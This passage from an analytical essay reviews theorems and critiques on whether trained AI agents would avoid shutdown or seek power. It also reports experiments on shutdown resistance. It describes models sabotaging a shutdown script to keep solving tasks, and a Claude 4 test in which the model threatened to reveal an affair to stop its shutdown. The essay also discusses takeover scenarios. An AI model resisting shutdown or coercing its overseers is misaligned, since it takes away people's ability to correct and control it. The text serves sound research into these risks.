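Since training never reached these states, we can swap their rewards without leaving the training-compatible set. Let r₀ be the reward for shutting down, which the agent collects once. Let r be the reward of another state that the agent can visit repeatedly, and let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. If V is greater than 1, shutting down can be optimal only if r₀ is greater than r. After the swap, the repeated visits are worth V × r₀, which is more than the r the agent would get for shutting down, so it avoids shutdown.

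With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside. With nine states, this is at least 90%.

An example shows why the discount rate matters. If the agent first reaches a state after ten steps and can then stay there, V is γ⁹/(1 − γ). This is 3.9 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.004 at γ = 0.5, so an agent that discounts heavily may prefer the immediate reward of shutting down.

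The assumption about negative rewards matters too. Suppose that shutting down gives a reward of −5 once, and every other state gives −1 per step. At γ = 0.9, staying on gives a discounted total of −10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and another state, shutting down gives only −1, so the agent has even more reason to do so.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as analytic, not experimental, and as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training. The second description is slightly generous, because the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned, so it covers uncertainty about the goal but not about the decision rule. A satisficer that shuts down whenever shutting down is good enough might do so both before and after the swap.

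The assumption of a uniform draw is the hardest to defend. If training left the rewards of new states completely open, the CoinRun agent should have moved in an arbitrary direction once the coin had been moved. Instead it went to the end of the level, so something it had learned in training carried over. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar objection. Current models learn general features of situations, so a model that complies with shutdown requests in familiar cases may well comply in unfamiliar ones. CoinRun supports this only in part, because the agent carried over the wrong goal.

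### Reward and goals

Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they assume that the agent has some goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, had already questioned whether we should think of reward as specifying a goal at all. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to the rewards it receives. He argues that reward in these methods only makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

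Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as a habit of picking up rubbish that it sees. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has never strengthened that motive. Turner therefore sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button. He uses the term "reward optimiser" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

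Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the rewarded place is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects.

Some learning algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy, but only if they explore thoroughly enough. The three-action learner could try every action because it started over after each attempt. A robot in the real world would soon destroy itself if it tried every action.

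This objection undermines any direct inference from "the optimal policy for this reward avoids shutdown" to "a system trained on this reward will avoid shutdown". It doesn't refute the training criterion, because f(X | u) describes only what trained policies do, not what they value. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, designers could redirect the agent by changing its reward, even though the reward never became its goal.

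But the agent's behaviour still has to change with the swap, and a language model's may not. What the model learned from human text before reinforcement learning may favour some outcomes whatever the reward. Turner also now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will pursue reward for its own sake, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a model spontaneously.

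### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues have also tested trained models directly, in a study published in 2026 that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive so far. They asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told each model that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it managed to answer later problems.

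OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

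Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also reports a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, who strengthened the wording further. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested when they explained how to allow the shutdown, which was to keep asking for the next task. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

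The second finding counts strongly against the idea that these models valued their own survival for its own sake, since the models were told they had more to lose. It counts less against an instrumental motive, because a model whose only goal was to get the problems solved might leave them to a more capable successor.

These figures are compatible with several decision rules. An optimiser whose goal was to finish the list would avoid an interruption. A model that imitated a conscientious worker might do the same, and so might one that followed instructions by habit, if it thought the instruction to finish took priority. Changing the prompt can change the goal, the model's understanding of the request, or both. The experiments show that instructions can redirect these models very effectively. But the experimenters chose the prompts by hand, so we can't infer from the results what share of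 an orbit of goals would lead to resistance.

Thorstad also describes a test that Anthropic reported for Claude 4 in 2025. The model had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A misunderstood command seems an unlikely explanation, but the model may have been imitating the human text it was trained on, which includes many stories in which a threatened character resorts to blackmail. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most capable trained systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome.

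### Changing the reward in a small world

Experimenters have more control when they train the agent themselves. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, simple environments where agents move from square to square. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Thorstad writes that agents given an ordinary reward for coins often learn to press the button because a longer game lets them collect more.

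Cullen and colleagues used a different reward, called DReST, which trains agents towards Thornley's proposal that they should have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. They measured how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths by

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\,\log_2\Pr(L=l),$$

where L is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, this reaches its maximum of 1 when each has a probability of 1/2. They also measured "usefulness", which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

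Changing the reward can produce agents that pursue coins competently without trying to prolong the game, but these agents can collect fewer coins than an ordinary optimiser. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. The optimiser always postpones shutdown and gets two. A perfectly neutral agent averages 1.5, yet still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, and notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

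This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to changing the decision rule. Like ordinary agents, its agents are trained to collect as many coins as possible in a game of a given length, but they choose differently between lengths. The experiment still changes the goal, because an agent that maximizes only the total number of coins and an agent with no preference between lengths have different goals.

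### How to separate the rule from the goal

To isolate the effect of the decision rule, an experimenter could keep the model, task and goals the same and change only how the final plan is selected. Suppose an agent can deliver one of three parcels and its operators plan to switch it off at noon. One parcel is ready in the morning. The other two arrive in the afternoon, so the agent can deliver one of them only if it postpones the switch-off. The experimenter assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the parcels in all six possible ways and records how often the agent postpones the switch-off under each assignment.

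Asking the model to "satisfice" would change its instructions but might not change how it chooses. It would be better to have the model propose plans and let a separate program select one by a known rule. The program could take the most valuable of ten proposals, draw at random from those worth at least 3, or accept the first proposal. If 5% of the model's proposals postpone the switch-off, a program that accepts the first proposal will choose such a plan 5% of the time. A program that takes the most valuable of ten could choose one up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time, with the same model and goals.

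If the system as a whole ignored labels, it would postpone the switch-off two-thirds of the time on average over the six goals, whatever its decision rule. A much lower average would mean either that the agent was biased against postponing or that it couldn't manage it. To tell which, the experimenter could repeat the task with the switch-off planned for the evening. If the agent then delivered the afternoon parcels whenever they were worth more, it was able to deliver them, and a bias would be the better explanation. An average well above two-thirds would suggest that the agent favoured staying on for reasons unrelated to the parcels.

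Such an experiment needs about 100 runs for each combination of goal and selection rule to distinguish a 60% chance of postponing from an even chance with reasonable confidence, and about 400 to distinguish a 55% chance. Testing six goals under three selection rules, with 100 runs per combination, would take 1,800 runs, and checking several wordings of the instructions would multiply that number.

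To test Turner's criterion, the experimenter would also have to repeat the training. The probability f(X | u) describes what training with a given reward tends to produce, and a single trained model is only one sample. At ε = 0.001, each trained policy in the three-action example always takes one action, but different training runs produce different policies. If we tested one policy a thousand times, we would see the same action every time and learn almost nothing about how the reward affects training. The 13 models in the shutdown study don't solve this problem, because they came from different training processes and nobody varied any one model's reward in a controlled way.

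## What a majority of possible goals says about an actual agent

Suppose a decision rule passes the test, and two goals favour survival for every one that favours death. We still can't say how likely an actual agent is to survive. An orbit includes each rearrangement of the utilities once, however unlikely it is that an agent would have that goal. To make a prediction, we need a probability w(u) for each goal. The agent then ends up in A with probability

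$$P(A)=\sum_u w(u)\,p(A\mid u).$$

### Weighting the six goals

If all six goals are equally likely, an optimising Pac-Man dies one time in three. Suppose his designers try to make him accept death and partly succeed, so that each of the two goals that rank death first has a probability of 0.3 and each of the other four has a probability of 0.1. The optimiser then dies 60% of the time, even though four of the six goals still favour survival.

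The ratio shows how unequal the goals' probabilities must be to reverse the prediction. If n goals lead an optimiser to B for every one that leads it to A, the optimiser is more likely to choose A only when the goals that lead to A are, on average, more than n times as likely as those that lead to B. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

Unequal weights also make the average depend on the decision rule. With equal weights, every rule that ignores labels has the same average. The table shows Pac-Man's probability of death under two sets of unequal weights. In the middle column, death is the best outcome with probability 0.6, and second-best or worst with probability 0.2 each. In the last column, the probabilities for best and worst are swapped.

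| Rule | Equal weights | Death usually best | Death usually worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Best of 2 draws | 33% | 42% | 24% |
| Satisficer, t = 3, uniform draw | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| Uniform draw | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Minimiser | 33% | 20% | 60% |

If the designers have succeeded in giving Pac-Man a goal best achieved by dying, weaker optimisation makes Pac-Man less likely to do what they intended. An agent that optimises less follows its goal less closely, whether the goal is good or bad.

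Turner and Tadepalli were aware of this limit. Their definition of multiple retargetability lets us exclude goals that nobody would use, but it counts the remaining goals equally. They also state that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power. In an online post a few months before that paper appeared, Turner wrote more bluntly that this kind of argument assumes the goals people might specify include every rearrangement of each goal, and he called the assumption unrealistic.

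The weights matter even when the ratio is very large. In the pixel-flipping example, about 10¹⁹⁶ goals favour survival for every one that favours dying, so a designer who picked goals blindly would practically never get one that favours dying. But a designer who could reliably make the agent value dying above everything else would get one every time. The difficulty of getting such a goal depends on how people give an agent its goal, which the count leaves out.

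### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

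Bostrom's thesis consists of Goal Realization and an inference from it to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad points out that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some extent, but hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

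The theorems support Goal Realization within their models, because Turner and colleagues show that states with more options tend to have a higher average optimal value. They also partly support Goal Pursuit, because they concern what agents choose, not only what would be useful to them. But Goal Pursuit is about what agents are likely to do, and the theorems only give the share of possible goals that would lead to a given choice.

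These results don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In Pac-Man, B contains a cherry and an apple, and neither harms anyone. Suppose instead that an agent can shut down, reach any of 99 harmless outcomes, or take over the world. If each of these 101 outcomes has a different utility, an optimiser avoids shutdown under 100 of every 101 goals but takes over the world under one. The result would be alarming if the agent could avoid shutdown only by overpowering everyone who might switch it off, because reaching any of the other 100 outcomes would then require a takeover. But we would need separate evidence that the agent was in that situation.

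### Do Thorstad's objections apply to the 2022 theorem?

Thorstad makes three objections to the 2021 paper on optimal policies and expects many of his remarks to apply to later theorems. We can check whether they apply to Turner and Tadepalli's generalisation.

One of Thorstad's objections is to what he calls *premise shifting*. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, then conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad thinks avoiding shutdown matters mainly for a later step in the argument. It explains why we couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why an agent would try. The objection applies equally to the 2022 theorem, which covers more decision rules but still compares only two sets of outcomes.

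Thorstad raises another objection with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem about optimal policies implies that going there is optimal under most reward functions. If we accept this, developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If we instead expect a sophisticated agent to treat all the sheep-counting states alike, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and we shouldn't conclude that it will avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state.

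This objection applies with more force to the 2022 theorem. If ten different dreams replace Pac-Man's death, ten of the twelve outcomes lie on the left, so he goes left with an average probability of 10/12 under every rule that ignores labels. Changing the list of outcomes can therefore make an optimiser, a satisficer or a uniform draw likely to go to Dreamland.

A defender of the theorems can reply that we should count only differences that the agent's goal could be about. If its goals concern the outside world, all ten dreams are one outcome, and most possible goals again favor survival. That is reasonable, but we then have to apply the same rule to the futures in which the agent survives. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips values millions of different futures equally if they contain the same number. The ratio therefore depends on an assumption about what goals are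 like, as it did when we had to decide whether button presses count as outcomes.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged goals are *motivationally inert*, meaning that they don't influence an agent that doesn't have them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but he could not easily have ended up with that goal. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 arrangements, 18 of which favour a crime, but having these extra options hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

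The 2022 theorem partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the 2021 model leaves out how agents learn their values. Turner and Tadepalli let the decision rule be a whole training process that takes the designers' reward as input. But they still count the possible rewards equally, and designers don't choose rewards at random, just as Thorstad's parents didn't choose his values at random.

His example has a weakness, though. We can dismiss the possibility that he values robbery because we know a lot about how people acquire values. We know much less about AI systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence about which goals are likely, but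 it is weak, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently during a long task. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is also evidence about which goals are likely, and it suggests that a learned goal can be wrong without being random.

Thorstad also mentions, but does not pursue, the challenge that artificial agents may not optimise goals at all. The 2022 theorem addresses this challenge more than his others.

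### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow assigns probabilities to an agent's possible desires instead of counting them. His agent, Sia, has a desire function that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. He assumes that this number has the same expected value for every outcome, that it is as likely to be above the expected value as below it by any given amount, and that learning the number for one outcome gives us no information about the others.

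Under these assumptions, in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer option X to option Y as the reverse. This holds even in the version of Pac-Man in which going right offers only a coin toss between the fruits. Four of the six goals favour going left when the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, but four of the six favour going right when they are 10, 1 and 0. If the distribution is centred on 5, Gallow's symmetry assumption gives these two orbits the same probability, so their effects cancel.

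In a one-off decision, no option can be more than 50% likely to be Sia's favourite, since it has only an even chance of being preferred to any one alternative. Gallow also proves that when there are n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her favourite, provided that no two options can lead to the same outcome. He thinks this condition is realistic because the way Sia brings something about is part of the outcome, and she may care about it. With three options, each is therefore between 25% and 50% likely to be her favourite.

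Within these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose that the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. If P(W) is the probability that an option leads to outcome W, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}.$$

The standard deviation of an option's expected utility is σ for a certain outcome, 0.71σ for a fair coin toss and 0.32σ for an even chance of ten outcomes. Uncertain options average over several outcomes, so their expected utilities tend to be closer to the middle and are less often the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. By the same method, a certain outcome has a 37% chance of being better than both of two separate coin tosses, or 43% if the other two options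 each have an even chance of ten outcomes.

Gallow doesn't think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improves her own cognition, she might leave more to chance, since she can't tell what she will choose afterwards.

Gallow also finds the bias towards having more choices later, which can pull in the opposite direction. Suppose that going left gives one certain outcome, and going right gives a choice of two plans. Sia goes right 67% of the time if both plans have certain outcomes, 63% if each is a coin toss between two outcomes of its own, and 57% if each spreads its probability over ten. With other numbers, Sia favours the side with fewer choices. Suppose the left offers two certain outcomes, and the right offers three plans that each spread their probability over a vast number of outcomes. All three plans are worth about the average, so Sia goes left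 whenever either certain outcome is better than average, which is 75% of the time. When a commenter raised a case like this, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The last bias Gallow finds is towards Sia keeping her desires, which she does two times out of three in the example described earlier. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. That doesn't contradict Gallow's result, which is only a probability for a particular kind of decision.

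One commenter objected to Gallow's assumption that an agent's values for different outcomes are independent, because we should expect an agent to value similar outcomes similarly. This affects the size of the bias towards larger menus. If Sia chooses between one outcome and a menu of ten, she takes the menu with probability 10/11 when all the values are independent. If the ten are so similar that she always values them equally, the probability falls to 1/2. Gallow answered critics of his distribution by asking which one they would use instead. That is a fair question, but anyone who wants to draw a prediction from the theorems has to answer it too.

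Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to choose it.

### Tarsney's ranking of positions by power

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow does. He defines a random agent as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution must make every rearrangement of the utilities equally likely, rule out no range of utility functions in advance, and make it almost certain that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares the positions an agent could move into, based on the set of outcome lotteries each one offers.

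| How position X compares with position Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | Is at least as likely to choose X |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies in the interior of X's set | Is more likely to choose X |

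The second row gives the strongest result. A lottery is in the interior of a set if the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery in the set. Suppose Y gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while X lets the agent raise any one of them to 0.4 and leave the others at 0.3. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the agent's expected utility is 5 with Y and 5.5 with X. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes does better with X, because it values at least one outcome above the average.

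The result is weaker when one option contains a copy of the other only after outcomes are relabelled. In Tarsney's example, one option is a single lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other is a menu of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first on the menu, so the menu contains a copy of it plus an extra lottery. But the agent prefers the single lottery whenever it values the first outcome above the second, and the menu when the reverse is true. These cases are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to prefer the menu.

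These comparisons leave many positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do better. With three outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- *Veto*: the agent eliminates one outcome, and each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2.
- *Boost*: the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and each of the other two then has a probability of 1/5.

An easy-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the boost. A hard-to-please agent, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. Rearranging the utilities changes neither comparison, so every goal in the first orbit favours the veto and every goal in the second favours the boost. If the utilities are 1, x and 0, the veto is better when (1 + x)/2 is greater than (3 + x)/5, that is, when x is greater than 1/3.

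Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and others in which nearly all are hard to please. Either ranking of the veto and the boost will therefore be wrong for random agents from some permitted distribution. So even if all rearrangements of a goal are equally likely, we may still need to know how its utilities are spread.

The exception is absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 10 and its worst is worth 0, and that it gets the worst if it tries to seize absolute power and fails. If it expects 5 without trying, it tries when the chance of success is above 50%. If it expects 9, the chance has to be above 90%. Tarsney therefore thinks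 we may learn little from his results about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to absolute power.

One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't always reduce another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves open when an agent would seek to disempower others.

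His results depend more on expected-utility maximisation than the orbit tendencies do. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 would find both X (worth 5.5) and Y (worth 5) acceptable, so it might choose either. With a threshold of 3, it would find it acceptable either to keep its 5 or to take a gamble for absolute power with a 40% chance of success (worth 4), so its tie-breaking rule would determine whether it gambles. An optimiser in the same position would refuse the gamble at a 40% chance of success and accept it at 60%.

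### What covering more decision rules adds

Turner and Tadepalli's wider theorem strengthens the case for concern by greatly weakening the objection that real systems don't behave optimally. Before 2022, that objection was an easy answer to the theorem about optimal policies. Now someone who thinks a satisficer or a Boltzmann-rational agent would be safe has to give a more specific reason, such as a tie-break that favours harmless plans, a trustworthy base distribution or good evidence about the agent's goal.

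But the wider theorem is this broad because it assumes very little about the agent. It covers an agent that has no goal and draws an outcome at random, and another that seeks whatever its utility function ranks lowest. These agents have the same options as an optimiser, and those options are enough to determine their average probability of ending up in B. We therefore learn more from the theorem about the option set than about what any of these agents is trying to do.

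The agents do differ in what they will give up to stay alive. Suppose we subtract a penalty for surviving from the utility of both fruits. Before the penalty, the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The table gives the number of goals that favour survival, then the number that favour death, leaving out ties.

| Rule | No cost | Cost of 3 | Cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
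| Satisficer, t = 3, uniform draw | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Uniform draw | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 6 and 0 |

The theorem applies only to the column with no cost, because a cost always lowers the value of the fruits, so the goals considered no longer include every rearrangement. When a fruit worth 10 is available and death is worth 5, an optimiser accepts a cost of 3 to survive, but not a cost of 6. The satisficer's majority for survival disappears at a cost of 3. The cost doesn't affect the uniform draw, and the minimiser is more likely to survive when the cost is high.

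Gaining power usually means giving something up. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A theorem that covers both optimisers and random choosers can't show how much either would sacrifice for power, and most people would call an agent power-seeking only if it sacrificed a lot.

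Those who are worried can best reply that we don't need a precise probability. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Someone who accepts this can argue from the theorems that if most rearrangements of a goal favour keeping control, a developer who expects an agent to give up control should be able to explain what makes that agent's actual goal different.

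Thorstad would reply that our ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't make the rearranged goals equally likely, and that the more policy interest existential risk from AI attracts, the stronger the argument for it needs to be. He also argues that we need substantive assumptions about how an agent learns, and what it learns from, to turn a count of goals into a prediction. This seems right as a criticism of using the theorems alone. It doesn't show that future systems will have benign goals, and his evidence from conversations with language models is too thin to show it either.

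Turner now partly agrees with the critics. He says that treating reward functions as goals was a misconception, and that he was wrong to disagree with someone who told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He delayed announcing the 2022 paper partly because he thought it might reinforce worries about utility maximisation that he had come to see as subtly mistaken. He still considers the 2022 paper better than the 2021 one for explaining the concern, because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

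Turner also still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about the utility functions an agent may use internally when it plans. On that reading, each internal goal should be weighted by the probability that training produces it. Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw from the goals compatible with training is one guess at those weights, and the CoinRun agent's behavior suggests that it is not very accurate.
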